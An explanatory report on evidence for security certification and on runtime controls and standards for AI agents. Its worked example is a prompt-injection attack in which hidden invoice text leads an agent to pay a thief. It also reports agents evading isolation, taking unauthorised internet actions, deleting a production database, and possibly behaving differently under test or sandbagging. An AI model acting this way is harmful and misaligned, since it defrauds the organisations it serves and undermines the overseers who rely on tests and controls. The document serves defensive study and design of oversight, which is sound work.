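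The size of the correlations also depends on the method. *Analyzing the security certifications landscape* (Jančár, Švenda and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, reported correlations of -0.12 for the number of flaws and -0.15 for their severity. The researchers had linked 615 of 5,107 certificates to known flaws, a much larger share than in the later study. Both versions found weak correlations in the direction that supporters of certification would hope for, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much a higher level helps.

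Counting flaws per product can also understate the damage from a flaw in a shared component. In a March 2026 presentation, the Janovsky team reported that a flaw in the cryptographic functions of one of the most widely used components would spread to about 70% of the products that depend on it.

### Cyber Essentials

The UK government launched Cyber Essentials in 2014 as a basic certificate for organisations of any size. It requires five controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user accounts, protection against malware, and prompt security updates. At the basic level, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. At the "Plus" level, an assessor also tests a sample of the organisation's systems. Certificates last a year. Some government contracts require one.

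Such, Ciholas and colleagues, in *Basic Cyber Hygiene*, tested the five controls on paper. They picked 200 vulnerabilities at random from the 10,488 published over two years, and examined how four small and medium-sized firms had set up their computers. At least one firm was exposed to 137 of the vulnerabilities. The researchers judged that the controls would deal fully with 95 of these (69%), partly with 40 (29%), and not at all with two. Most of the partial cases depended on the software's maker releasing a patch. Installing updates helped against more vulnerabilities than any other control.

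The study, which the UK government sponsored, is evidence that the controls work, not that certification does. The researchers assumed that firms would follow the controls almost perfectly, including installing every patch correctly and on time. A firm that neglects its updates would do worse even if it were certified, and one that installs them would do just as well without a certificate. The study also covered only remote attacks that exploit technical flaws with widely available tools. This excludes dishonest employees and most phishing, where an attacker tricks someone into opening a file or revealing a password.

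*Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) analyzed real attacks. A security company supplied reports on 50 incidents, 45 of them detailed enough to use. For each of those 45, the researchers diagrammed the steps that led to the damage and marked where a control could have stopped the attacker.

In one ransomware attack, the intruder got in through either a malicious email or an unpatched flaw. The company couldn't determine which, according to its report. Updates or malware protection could have kept the intruder out. After the break-in, limits on user accounts could have stopped the malware from creating new accounts, and a firewall could have blocked remote connections to the victim's machines.

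Badva and colleagues concluded that the five controls could stop most of the attacks at an early stage. Once an intruder got further inside, the victims often also needed measures that the scheme doesn't require, such as backups and monitoring. Updates mattered less than in the earlier study. These results probably overstate the controls' effectiveness, because it is easier to see where a control would have helped when the attacker's route is known. The incidents also all came from one company's clients.

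Some organisations have suffered high-profile compromises while they were certified. After these compromises, the dissertation *Mind the security gap* investigated how attackers got past the certification scheme's controls.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), the government's own evaluation, didn't measure attacks because, it explains, successful ones may be rare and organisations may not want to disclose them. It instead surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never been certified. Of the holders, 82% were confident that the controls had improved their protection. But organisations without a certificate were about as confident in their own security, so confidence is poor evidence that the scheme works.

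The survey contains evidence of selection. The consultants asked certificate holders to rate, from 1 to 10, how fully they would have adopted each control without the scheme, and the average ratings ranged from 8.4 to 9.2. Some holders may have overstated their answers, but if the ratings are roughly right, the scheme mostly certified firms that would have had the controls anyway. Holders were also more worried about an attack than non-holders, at 5.8 out of 10 against 3.7. The consultants think certification made holders more aware of the risks, but firms that were already worried may have been more likely to apply.

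Pye Tait Consulting also repeat a claim, from a 2015 report on the same research by Such and his co-workers, that the controls mitigated 99% of vulnerabilities. The 99% must include partial mitigation, because Badva and colleagues report that only 131 out of 200 were fully mitigated.

### Fewer insurance claims

The most striking figures on Cyber Essentials come from insurance. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government body behind the scheme, suggested in 2023 that certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than others with the same policy. A year later, it reported that they were 92% less likely to make a claim. The minister for cyber security, Feryal Clark, took this as proof that the scheme worked, saying "We can now prove that it does", according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*.

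In the example of the 1,000 firms, selection alone produced a difference in claims of up to 80% with a useless certificate. For selection to produce a 92% difference, careless firms would have to be at least twelve times as likely to claim as careful ones, even if only careful firms had certified. That ratio seems high, so selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference, though it could explain most of it.

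The claims data have other problems too. The 92% figure comes from the company that provides the free insurance bundled with the certificate. An organisation may forget it has a free policy and not claim after a breach. Size could also matter, because more than two-thirds of basic certificates go to organisations with fewer than 50 staff. If the insurer's uncertified customers were larger, they would probably have made more claims anyway.

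NCSC's *Cyber Essentials FAQs* reports that security incidents fell by around 80% after St James's Place, a wealth-management company, required its partner firms to get the Plus certificate. Selection is less of a concern here because the firms had no choice. But there was no comparison group, so the fall could partly reflect other changes at the same time or an unusually bad period beforehand.

The government could get a much better answer by offering free certification to a random half of the small firms that want it, then counting breaches in both halves. The trial would have to be large because breaches are uncommon. If the certificate cut the yearly breach rate from 6% to 4%, and every firm took up the offer, researchers would need about 1,900 firms in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This seems feasible for a scheme that certified more than 31,000 organisations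 in the year to February 2024. Many uncertified firms would also be available to recruit, since The Record reports that under 1% of eligible organisations have taken up the scheme.

### Hospitals

Some of the better studies are of American hospitals, which have detailed public records of both their breaches and their technology. A federal programme to encourage electronic health records asked hospitals to attest that they met certain standards, including protecting patients' data, which is closer to self-attestation than to certification.

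Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, then compared how breaches changed in each group. For example, if breaches fell from 10 to 6 at hospitals that had attested and from 10 to 8 at the others, the estimated effect of attestation would be two fewer breaches, not four, because breaches would probably have fallen by two without it.

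Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by their staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation had no apparent link with deliberate breaches by insiders.

This method controls for lasting differences between hospitals, such as one always having been more careful, but not for changes that happened around the same time as attestation, such as the arrival of a better security manager. The early rise in accidents is also hard to interpret, because staff may have made more mistakes with unfamiliar systems, or hospitals may have become better at noticing mistakes.

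Breaches can also affect compliance, so it is harder to tell which caused the other. *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), an earlier study of 243 hospitals, found that breaches hurt compliance at hospitals with mature security operations, while compliance had no effect on those hospitals' actual security. The study measured how compliant hospitals thought they were, which may differ from what an assessor would find.

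*When Do IT Security Investments Matter* (Angst, Block and colleagues, 2017) used records of more than 5,000 hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013 to examine whether hospitals that bought more security technology had fewer breaches. The researchers classed hospitals as "substantive" adopters if they had made new systems part of their daily work, and as "symbolic" adopters if they had the technology largely for show. Buying more technology reduced breaches only at substantive adopters, and even there the benefit took time.

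Block compares symbolic adopters to homeowners who put up an alarm company's sign but never switch on the alarm. According to the University of Alberta's *Integrating IT security into corporate culture is hard to do well* (2018), she said symbolic adopters can have fewer breaches than serious ones. A study covering only the first year or two could therefore make symbolic adoption look more effective. Serious adopters may also discover breaches that others miss.

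This research is weakened by the fact that nobody observed how seriously any hospital took security. A statistical model sorted hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time and by characteristics such as size and ownership. The researchers then interpreted one group, which tended to contain smaller, for-profit or religious hospitals, as symbolic adopters. Concluding from this that symbolic adoption leads to more breaches is partly circular. Small hospitals might do worse because they have less money or fewer specialists, even if they take security just as seriously.

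### Studies that start with a breach

Evidence on ISO 27001, the standard for managing information security, is much thinner. PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014 2015* reports that none of the companies in a survey of major breaches held the certificate at the time. PECB is a certification company, so it has an interest in the result. More importantly, the finding means little unless we know how many similar companies were certified. If 2% were, and the certificate gave no protection, a list of 20 breached companies would still include no certified ones about two-thirds of the time.

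In a thesis, Pandey examined 40 major breaches from 2014–2015 and 2019–2024 and compared certified with uncertified victims. The comparison can help identify missing controls, and Pandey points to those for access, operations and suppliers. Because the sample leaves out companies that had no breaches, it can't show whether certified companies suffer fewer of them.

Verizon found that none of the breached card businesses it investigated fully complied with PCI DSS, but this finding has a similar limitation, because most businesses fail at least one requirement anyway.

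Other studies of ISO 27001 surveyed companies or tracked share prices instead of measuring breaches. Mirtsch et al. asked 125 certified German companies about their motives and the effects they had noticed, but had no uncertified group for comparison. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* examined 111 announcements of ISO 27001 certification and found that share prices tended to rise afterward, but investors may have been reacting to the prospect of new contracts rather than a lower risk of a breach.

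### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | Method | Sample | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Janovsky and colleagues | Correlation of assurance level with known flaws | 5,356 Common Criteria certificates, minus smart cards | No clear link with number of flaws; lower severity at higher levels | No uncertified products |
| Such and colleagues | Expert judgement of five controls | 137 relevant vulnerabilities, four firms | 69% fully mitigated, 29% partly | Assumes near-perfect use of the controls |
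| Badva and colleagues | Reconstruction of real attacks | 45 incidents | Controls could stop most attacks early | Hindsight |
| Pye Tait Consulting | Surveys | 606 certificate holders, 516 others | 82% of holders confident in the controls | Did not measure attacks |
| Cyber Essentials insurance data, from the NCSC | Comparison of claims | Insured organisations | 92% less likely to claim | Selection |
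| Kwon and Johnson (2018) | Matched comparison over time | US hospitals | Short-term fall in outside attacks; mixed results for accidents | Other changes at the same time |
| Angst and colleagues | Statistical model of breach risk over time | Over 5,000 US hospitals | Technology helped only serious adopters | Seriousness inferred, not observed |
| PECB on ISO 27001 | List of breached companies | Major breaches, 2014–2015 | No certified victims | No rate for companies without breaches |
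| Verizon on PCI DSS | Investigations after breaches | Breached card businesses | None fully compliant | Few businesses are fully compliant anyway |

The largest reported benefits come from the comparisons that account least for selection. Kwon and Johnson accounted for it most thoroughly and found a temporary benefit against outside attackers. Their hospitals were attesting to a broad programme rather than passing a technical test, so this result doesn't show that certification does nothing. But the 80% and 92% figures are probably well above the certificate's true effect.

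### Features that go with better results

The best-supported feature of certification is a set of concrete technical controls. Two studies with different methods found that the Cyber Essentials controls would block many common attacks. Patching, for example, removes flaws that attackers could otherwise use. Such controls are also easier to check than how a company manages risk, much as a browser can check whether a site uses HTTPS.

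There is less evidence that a short list works better than a long one, because neither study compared the two. Pye Tait Consulting found that, of 53 organisations with ISO 27001 but not Cyber Essentials, 42% met only some of the five basic controls. So a company can pass a much broader assessment and still lack some basic protections. The sample is small, though, and the companies reported their own answers.

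Support for independent testing is moderate, and much of it is indirect. Common Criteria products that underwent more independent testing had less severe flaws, but the link was modest and may have other causes. The Gujarat experiment is much stronger evidence that independent assessors report more honestly when the company they assess doesn't choose or pay them, but it was about pollution, not security. Cyber Essentials could provide a more direct test, because its two levels require the same controls and only Plus includes independent testing. An insurer could compare claims from similar firms at each level, although firms that choose the harder test may be more careful to begin with.

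The evidence that real adoption matters comes mainly from Angst and colleagues, whose method can't confirm how seriously hospitals took security. Verizon's records make their explanation more plausible, since many card businesses let controls lapse between yearly assessments. A control that nobody uses is also unlikely to have much effect. It is still uncertain whether certification can bring about real adoption or mostly rewards firms that would have done the work anyway.

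## How runtime controls on AI agents work, and the rival specifications

An AI agent may pay unfamiliar bank accounts even if the company using it has told it not to. The newsletter Resilient Cyber describes a coding agent that deleted a production database in nine seconds, even though it could list the safety rules it had broken.

A check in ordinary software is more dependable. In a test that Microsoft published in August 2026, a defensive prompt reduced an agent's rule violations only from 8% to 6%, while a coded rule reduced them to zero. The rule withheld customer records that had labels such as "vip" or "restricted". It also worked in business areas it was not written for, but only because every system labelled its records the same way.

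### One payment, step by step

Suppose the agent reads the €4,800 invoice, follows the hidden text, and asks to pay the thief's account. The request goes to the host, the program that runs the agent and connects its model to outside tools. This host uses the Agent Control Specification, a free design for runtime controls that Microsoft released in June 2026.

The host pauses at a hook before the payment tool runs. Microsoft defines eight hooks: when the agent starts and stops, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the final output. A check after the tool call would come too late to stop a payment, but it can still keep a confidential record from reaching the model.

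Next, the host gathers context: the account number and amount, the name of the employee who gave the agent the job, and a history of what the agent has read and done. Other programs can add evidence, such as an estimate of how likely the invoice is to contain hidden instructions. According to Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the control stores nothing between calls, so the host must send the complete context with each call.

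The control then applies the company's policy. In plain pseudocode, a short one might look like this:

```
before the tool "send_payment" runs:
    if the account is not on the approved list:
        verdict = ESCALATE
    else if the amount is above €5,000:
        verdict = ESCALATE
    else:
        verdict = ALLOW

if an error stops this check:
    verdict = DENY
```

The thief's account is not on the list, so the verdict is ESCALATE, which sends the payment to a human. Microsoft has three verdicts besides ALLOW and ESCALATE. DENY blocks the action, WARN lets it proceed with a warning, and TRANSFORM changes it, for example by removing confidential text. The last two lines of the policy make the control fail closed, meaning an error blocks the action. Otherwise, a thief could get a payment through by crashing the check.

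The host now has to enforce the verdict. It holds the payment and shows the request to someone in accounts, who phones the supplier on the number already on file and learns that the supplier has not changed banks. If no approver is available, the host must block the payment.

Finally, the software writes a record. Microsoft's standard record leaves out the details of tool calls to protect confidential data, so it would show that the control escalated a payment but would omit the account number. A rival specification, Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM), requires a signed receipt that includes those details. The receipt helps an investigator, but the company then has to protect another store of sensitive data.

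### Where the control can fail

A hook is useful only if every payment passes through it. If the agent can write and run its own programs, and finds the bank login on the same computer, it may be able to contact the bank directly. The reference monitor of 1972 had to check every access for the same reason. In *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, Bhushan (2026) describes research evaluations at OpenAI in which models got around isolation controls and entered other organisations' systems.

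Moving the check to a place the agent can't avoid may leave it with less context. Errico (2026), in *Vanta donates AARM to the Cloud Security Alliance*, compares four places to put it:

- A gateway between the agent and its tools is hard to bypass. It has the account number and amount, but may not have the invoice or the employee's original request.
- Code inside the agent has the full context, but developers must build it into each agent.
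- A check in the operating system is the hardest to bypass. It may detect only that a program has connected to the bank, so AARM does not accept it as the sole control.
- Some agent vendors provide their own hooks. These must run before the action takes effect, and the customer depends on the vendor to provide them.

Errico recommends combining several of these, but a company that uses many agent products may not be able to. The security company Gen found that it could block an action on one platform but not detect the same action on another, because the second platform never reported it. Gen has published another specification to deal with this.

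The control can also receive the wrong context. If the host reads the approved list from the agent's own notes, the agent might have added the thief's account because of the hidden text. An incomplete history is also a problem. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read customer data and may send email. Each action is acceptable by itself, but an email to an outsider just after the agent has read customer data could be a leak. A control with no record of the earlier action will allow the email.

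AARM therefore requires controls to compare each action with the user's original request. One way is to convert both into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure the distance between the lists. If an employee asked for a summary of quarterly revenue and the agent tries to send financial records to an outside address, the distance should be large. This method would probably miss the invoice fraud, because the employee asked the agent to pay invoices and it is paying one. The simple comparison of account numbers works better here.

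The policy itself may allow too much. The one above covers only the "send_payment" tool, so an agent that can also update supplier records could add the new account to the approved list and then pay it without breaking either rule. Bhushan describes a real case of excessive access at the UK AI Security Institute, which ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, including an attempt to add malicious code to a public software project. The test environment allowed more than the testers had intended, so the agents did not have to break out of it.

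A policy that is too strict causes other problems. If it escalates every payment to a new supplier and the company adds dozens of suppliers a week, managers may tell the technical staff to loosen it. In Errico's example, an agent asks to delete database records. A blanket ban would prevent disasters but also stop the agent when a user has asked it to clean up test data.

Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* makes the host responsible for enforcement. The control only issues a verdict, so even a correct one has no effect if the host doesn't enforce it. For example, a faulty host could log that a payment was denied and send the money anyway. The IETF draft proposal *Agent Control Delivery Evidence* (2026) would require separate evidence that a system received an instruction and that it carried out the instruction.

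The human reviewer is the last safeguard and often a weak one. Agents can make hundreds of tool calls a minute. If an agent made 200 a minute and the policy escalated 2% of them, a reviewer would have to judge four a minute and would probably start approving them without looking. Errico also cites research in which attackers forged approval requests, so that the reviewer approved one action and the agent carried out another. Resilient Cyber recommends reserving human review for cases the policy cannot decide, which makes the policy's quality matter even more.

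### Interface standards and safety standards

Standards for these controls can cover interfaces or safety. An interface standard specifies where a check connects and what format its messages take, so that one company's control works with another company's agent. A safety standard specifies which checks must exist and how well they must work. In electrical equipment, an interface standard sets the shape of the plug, while a safety standard limits how hot the wiring may get. A host could fully comply with an interface standard while using a policy that allows everything.

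Microsoft's Agent Control Specification is mainly an interface standard. A company writes its policy once and can use it with agents built on different software. In Microsoft's example, a policy forbids an email agent from sending messages to outside addresses, and two hosts in different programming languages return the same verdict from the same file. Microsoft's conformance tests check this consistency, not whether the policy is good. The requirement to fail closed is a safety rule, but each company decides which hooks to use and what to forbid.

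According to its documentation, the specification was still in public preview and its details might change. IBM, KPMG and the network security company Aviatrix tried it early and praised it on Microsoft's site. These endorsements come from business partners and do not show how well the specification works against attacks.

A separate project with the same initials, the Agent Control Standard, had launched a few days earlier, on 27 May 2026. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the agent security company Zenity, helped create it and coordinated it with his colleague Rock Lambros. A vendor that advertises "ACS support" could therefore mean either document.

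The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* is also an interface standard. It defines how agent platforms expose hooks and how safety policies can use them. The host sends each proposed action to a separate program, called a Guardian Agent, which can allow, deny or modify the action, ask a human, or postpone the decision.

Version 0.1.0 of the Agent Control Standard has 16 hooks, twice as many as Microsoft's. The additional hooks cover events such as storing a memory or starting a second agent. Only a handful of the 16 are compulsory, including those before and after a tool call. Optional packages called profiles add other features. One requires a live inventory of the agent's models and tools. Another strengthens the log, which links its entries so that a later change to one breaks the chain. In the basic version, the links do not have to cover the full content of each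 request, so someone might be able to alter an account number afterwards without breaking the chain.

When the host and the Guardian Agent connect, each deployment declares which profiles it supports. The Guardian Agent can refuse a host if it needs a profile that the host doesn't declare. But the specification describes no outside test of whether a declaration is true, so it relies on self-attestation.

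*Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) calls the Agent Control Standard the first open specification for governing agents as they run. Fogel works for Pillar Security, which is a founding contributor to the standard and is adopting it in its products. AARM had already come out in February, though it describes a whole security system rather than a message format. Adoption was at an early stage that summer. In June, *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026) offered the project working connections to two popular coding agents, which would let users add the controls without changing the agents' code.

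### AARM and its conformance review

AARM is closer to a safety standard because it specifies which checks a product must have. Errico developed the idea while working at Vanta, which sells compliance software. In late April 2026 Vanta gave the specification to the CSAI Foundation, part of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that writes security standards for cloud computing. Virtualization Review's *CSAI Foundation Expands Agentic AI Security Push* (2026) reports that Errico will continue to lead AARM's development.

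A product must meet six core requirements. It must intercept actions before they run, keep a history of the session, judge actions against both policy and the user's request, support five types of decision, produce signed receipts, and identify the people and programs behind each action. It may not have a mode that skips the policy check. Three further requirements cover tracking changes in the agent's aims, sending records to other security systems, and limiting the agent's access rights.

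Resilient Cyber, whose author helps lead the AARM group, says that outsiders can check these requirements objectively. That is true of some of them. For example, a tester can try a forbidden payment and see whether it goes through. But none of the core requirements in the newsletter's detailed list sets a minimum share of attacks that a product must catch. Two products could both compare actions with the user's request, even if one is much worse at it.

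A company can use AARM's "Aligned" label without any review, but the "Conformant" label requires one. A Conformant company also needs paying customers for a product in use, a recognised certificate or audit such as ISO 27001 or SOC 2, and a commitment to continued benchmarking. Of the 42 companies on AARM's list in April, only Noma Security, Runlayer and Formal had the Conformant label.

Errico originally conducted the reviews on half-day video calls but could not keep up with demand, so an AI agent now interviews each vendor for about an hour. It asks which policy or system meets each requirement and who is responsible for it, and it rejects a "yes" that isn't backed by a document or screenshot. The working group still makes the final decision. Errico reports that vendors who thought they were nearly finished often came away with a list of gaps.

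The evidence still comes from the vendor, and a screenshot can show that a setting exists without showing that it stops an attack. The fake shop that Rahaman and colleagues built to test card-industry scanning firms would be a better model. Reviewers could connect the product to an agent, give it invoices with hidden instructions, and count how many payments reach the thief. The working group's role is also awkward, because Conformant companies must take part in the AARM community. Competitors may be strict with one another, but they share an interest in making the label popular.

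More companies have since passed. Airia (2026) announced in August that its gateway for AI tools had achieved conformance.

| | Agent Control Specification | Agent Control Standard | AARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Microsoft | Contributors led by Zenity staff | Herman Errico |
| Owner | Microsoft | OWASP's generative AI project, since September | CSAI Foundation, since April |
| Licence | MIT | MIT | MIT |
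| Main contents | 8 hooks, a message format, 5 verdicts | 16 hooks, a message format, 5 verdicts, optional profiles | 6 core requirements, 3 extended |
| Conformance test | Different versions of the software must return the same verdict | None from outside; deployments declare their profiles | Interview with evidence, then a working-group decision |
| Known adoption | Public preview; early trials at IBM, KPMG and others | Early; Pillar Security is adopting it | 3 conformant companies in April, at least 4 by August |
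| Type | Interface | Interface | Safety, mainly which checks must exist |

The MIT licence lets anyone use, change and sell software based on a document. This makes a specification easy to adopt, but a vendor can also implement half of it and still use its name in advertising, unless someone controls who may use the name.

### OWASP's lists

OWASP, which maintains the Top Ten for web applications, has also published several documents on AI. The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. Its first entry, agent goal hijacking, covers the invoice attack.

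In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) updated a broader list for applications that use language models and announced that the Agent Control Standard had joined the project. The new edition compares expert opinion with records of thousands of real incidents. *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is...* (Constantin, 2026) reports that "excessive agency" rose from sixth place to third. Excessive agency means giving an AI system more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, such as letting an invoice agent edit supplier records.

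These lists name dangers but don't set requirements that a product can pass or fail, so they are neither interface standards nor safety standards. Vendors may still claim to cover them, and buyers should check such claims against the original lists. For instance, Resilient Cyber matches AARM's requirements to OWASP risks numbered AA1 to AA10, but OWASP's published agent list uses the codes ASI01 to ASI10.

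OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard is closer to what a certifier would need, because it turns general dangers into individual requirements that a tester can check, including some for agents. This makes it a safety standard. OWASP has traditionally left the checking to others rather than certifying products itself.

### The protocol between agents and tools

The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an interface standard for tool calls. Before it existed, developers often had to build a separate connection for each combination of agent and tool. With MCP, a payment company can run a small program, called a server, that shows any compatible agent which tools it offers and what information each one needs.

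Bucknall and colleagues cite a count of more than 70,000 possible MCP servers in February 2026, about 15 months after Anthropic released the protocol. The internet took about two decades to reach a similar number of connected computers. Anthropic's competitor OpenAI began supporting MCP in March 2025, which made the protocol more attractive to tool makers.

MCP has had a standard method of authorisation since March 2025, but servers do not have to use it. Authorisation establishes whether an agent may use a server at all, so it would stop a stranger's agent from using the company's payment system. It would not stop the payment to the thief, because the company has given its own agent access to that system.

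Even servers that use authorisation often implement it badly. Bucknall and colleagues cite tests in which 96.6% of such servers had a flaw in how they registered new agents. Some of these flaws let an attacker intercept login codes. The protocol adopted a different method in November 2025 but kept the old one as a fallback so that existing connections would still work.

Compatibility was also an issue in April 2026, when the company OX Security reported that MCP's official software could run harmful commands if an attacker altered an agent's settings. One proposed fix would have let agents start only verified servers, but would have broken how every existing server of that type starts. Anthropic replied that the protocol relies on the settings being trustworthy, and that developers who build on it must protect them. Bucknall and colleagues expect such fixes to become harder as MCP grows,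 much as encryption was hard to add to the web. They do not claim to have shown that this has already happened to MCP.

A malicious server can also defeat a runtime control. An unofficial server for the email service Postmark worked as expected for 15 versions, then began secretly copying users' emails to an outsider. A check before the tool call would have shown only an ordinary email to a permitted recipient, because the server made the copy after the check. To detect the copying, a company using the server would have needed to inspect its code or monitor the data it sent out.

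### Who decides what MCP requires

In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new part of the Linux Foundation. Anyone can propose a change to the protocol, but two lead maintainers, who rank above six core maintainers, have the final say. The lead maintainers hold their positions for life, and only they can propose changes to how the project is run.

The foundation gives most of its power to eight top-tier members, the maximum its charter allows: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Each appoints one person to the governing board and one to the technical committee. The next tier of members shares a single board seat, and the others have none. For the first three years, Anthropic, Block and OpenAI, which contributed the original projects, can each veto changes to the charter.

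Bucknall and colleagues contrast this with the Internet Engineering Task Force, where a committee of ten randomly chosen participants fills many senior positions. Another committee chosen in the same way can remove a leader by a three-quarters vote. The Task Force is less open in practice than under its rules, since the most active 10% of contributors wrote 32% to 42% of its drafts in the 2010s. But MCP users have no formal way to remove a leader. PyTorch, an AI software project that also has a single dominant leader, at least lets a large majority of its core maintainers remove that person.

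A small leadership could improve security faster than a large committee. MCP's two lead maintainers could change the protocol to require every agent to consult a control before making a payment, without years of negotiation. They could also refuse such a requirement, perhaps because the extra work would slow adoption or burden their employers' products. Bucknall and colleagues do not accuse anyone of abusing this power. Developers who disagree can copy MCP and start a rival version, but they would struggle to find support because many of the companies that could back it already support MCP.

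## What a certificate for agent controls could show

Suppose the vendor of the invoice-paying agent wants a certificate to show its customers. An assessor could examine both the software that checks each payment and the model that generates the payment requests. The software is ordinary code, and the assessor can establish some facts about it with near certainty. But the assessor can only test the model on a sample of cases and estimate how often it goes wrong.

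### The control and the model

The 1972 panel required a reference monitor to check every access, resist tampering and be small enough to analyse completely. A runtime control can come close to meeting all three requirements.

To find out whether every payment passes through the hook, the assessor looks for other routes to the bank. If only the control holds the bank login, and a firewall blocks all other connections from the agent's computer, the agent has no other way to pay. The assessor can read the settings and then try to connect to the bank directly. To find out whether the agent could tamper with the control, the assessor checks whether the agent's account has permission to change the policy, the list of approved suppliers or the log.

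The decision to allow or refuse an agent's action can be simple. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that reduces each tool call to three facts (the actor, the action and its target) and looks them up in a set of rules outside the model. It refuses anything the rules don't expressly permit, and it also refuses if there is an error or timeout. An assessor can read such rules line by line, which nobody can usefully do with the billions of numbers inside a language model. But the program that evaluates the rules is much larger than the rules themselves, so the assessor would need other evidence that it works.

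Some rules still depend on the model to follow them. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, an agent may install software if it notifies the head of security by a deadline. The control passes this duty to the agent as text and raises an alarm if the agent misses the deadline. An assessor could certify that the alarm works, but not that the agent will send the notice.

Whether the agent resists hidden instructions also depends on the model, as does any control that uses a model to judge whether an invoice looks suspicious. Koch cites research in which models that behaved safely in text did not reliably do so when they called tools, so testing a model's text responses is a poor substitute for testing its actions.

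For the invoice agent, an assessor might truthfully certify that no payment can go to an unlisted account without human approval. The assessor could also certify in how many tests hidden text fooled the agent, but not that it never will.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

If the agent fails in a fraction *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly use the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5% as the 95% upper bound. When *p* is small, (1 − *p*)ⁿ is close to e^(−*pn*). Since e^(−3) is about 0.05, the bound is roughly 3/*n*.

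After 3,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. An agent with that rate would fail about 1,000 times in a million actions. The true rate may be far lower, but these tests can't show that. A single failure among the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%. The assessor would need about three million tests without a failure to lower the bound to one in a million.

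The accounting firm KPMG (2026) announced in August that one of its agent systems had earned AIUC-1, a certificate for AI agents, after "more than 900 technical tests", but didn't publish how many the system passed. Even if it passed all 900, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 0.33%. The tests also covered several problems, including false statements, unsafe content and prompt injection. If a quarter of them dealt with prompt injection and the system passed all 225, the bound for that attack would be 1.3%.

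A failure rate also depends on which inputs are counted. If all 3,000 tests were malicious invoices, the 0.1% applies to malicious invoices and not to ordinary ones. A company that receives 50 malicious invoices a year would expect at most one failure in 20 years, provided real attacks resemble the tests.

### Attackers choose their cases

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the agent will meet in use. That assumption is reasonable for misread digits, but a thief doesn't choose invoices at random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 fools the agent. A run of 3,000 random tests has a 74% chance of missing it, but a thief who finds it can put it in every invoice they send.

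Persistence also helps attackers. Against an agent that fails one time in a thousand, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A blog post, *The NIST AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), reports tests in which allowing 25 attempts raised attackers' success rate from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Some tasks therefore seem to have been much easier to attack than others. An assessor who repeats one attack 3,000 times learns mostly how the agent responds to that attack.

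Attackers may also get better tools after the tests. A certificate based on attacks by the best AI model available in spring could be out of date by winter, even if the vendor has changed nothing.

The agent may also behave differently when it is being tested. Test invoices may have odd supplier names or bank accounts that don't exist, and a capable model might recognise them and take more care. More tests of the same kind would not help, since the agent could pass them all and still fail in use. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors investigate a related behaviour called sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Auditors would do this using access to the model's internal workings, which outside testers rarely have.

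The account check avoids this problem. An assessor can send forbidden payments directly to the control, without using the model, and the control applies the same rule to test payments and real ones.

### How well agent defences score

Published results for defences that depend on a model's judgement are far from a 0.1% failure rate. Koch collects several from public benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks:

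- On Agent-SafetyBench, no agent had a safety score above 60%.
- On WebGuard, leading models without special safeguards recognised fewer than 60% of high-risk actions on websites.
- A defence called ToolSafe, which checks each step, cut harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average. It also improved the completion of legitimate tasks by about 10%.

All of these results are older than the models released in autumn 2026, and both agents and attackers may have improved since. Researchers have also repeatedly defeated defences that performed well in their developers' own tests. Koch warns that badly designed tasks or scoring can distort a benchmark's results.

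Explicit rules do better, but even a complete system of them can let violations through. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines rules on identity, data, budgets and human approval. In the paper's own evaluation, the system intervened in 94.8% of the events that broke policy, missing about one in 19, and agents completed 86.9% of their tasks.

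### Changes that end a certificate's validity

An agent can change more often than a phone receives security patches. Its vendor may switch to a new model, rewrite its standing instructions, connect another tool or widen its permissions. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They want findings to lapse automatically when an important assumption behind them no longer holds.

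Not every change affects every finding. For the invoice agent, the consequences might look like this:

| Change | Finding that all payments pass the account check | Results of prompt-injection tests |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Still holds, unless the model finds a route the assessor missed | Lapse, because they measured the old model |
| New prompt | Still holds | Need repeating, because wording affects how the agent responds |
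| New tool | Lapses until the assessor checks whether the tool can pay or edit the supplier list | Need repeating for tasks that could use the tool |
| New permission | Lapses if it gives access to the bank, the list or the policy | Need repeating for the actions it allows |

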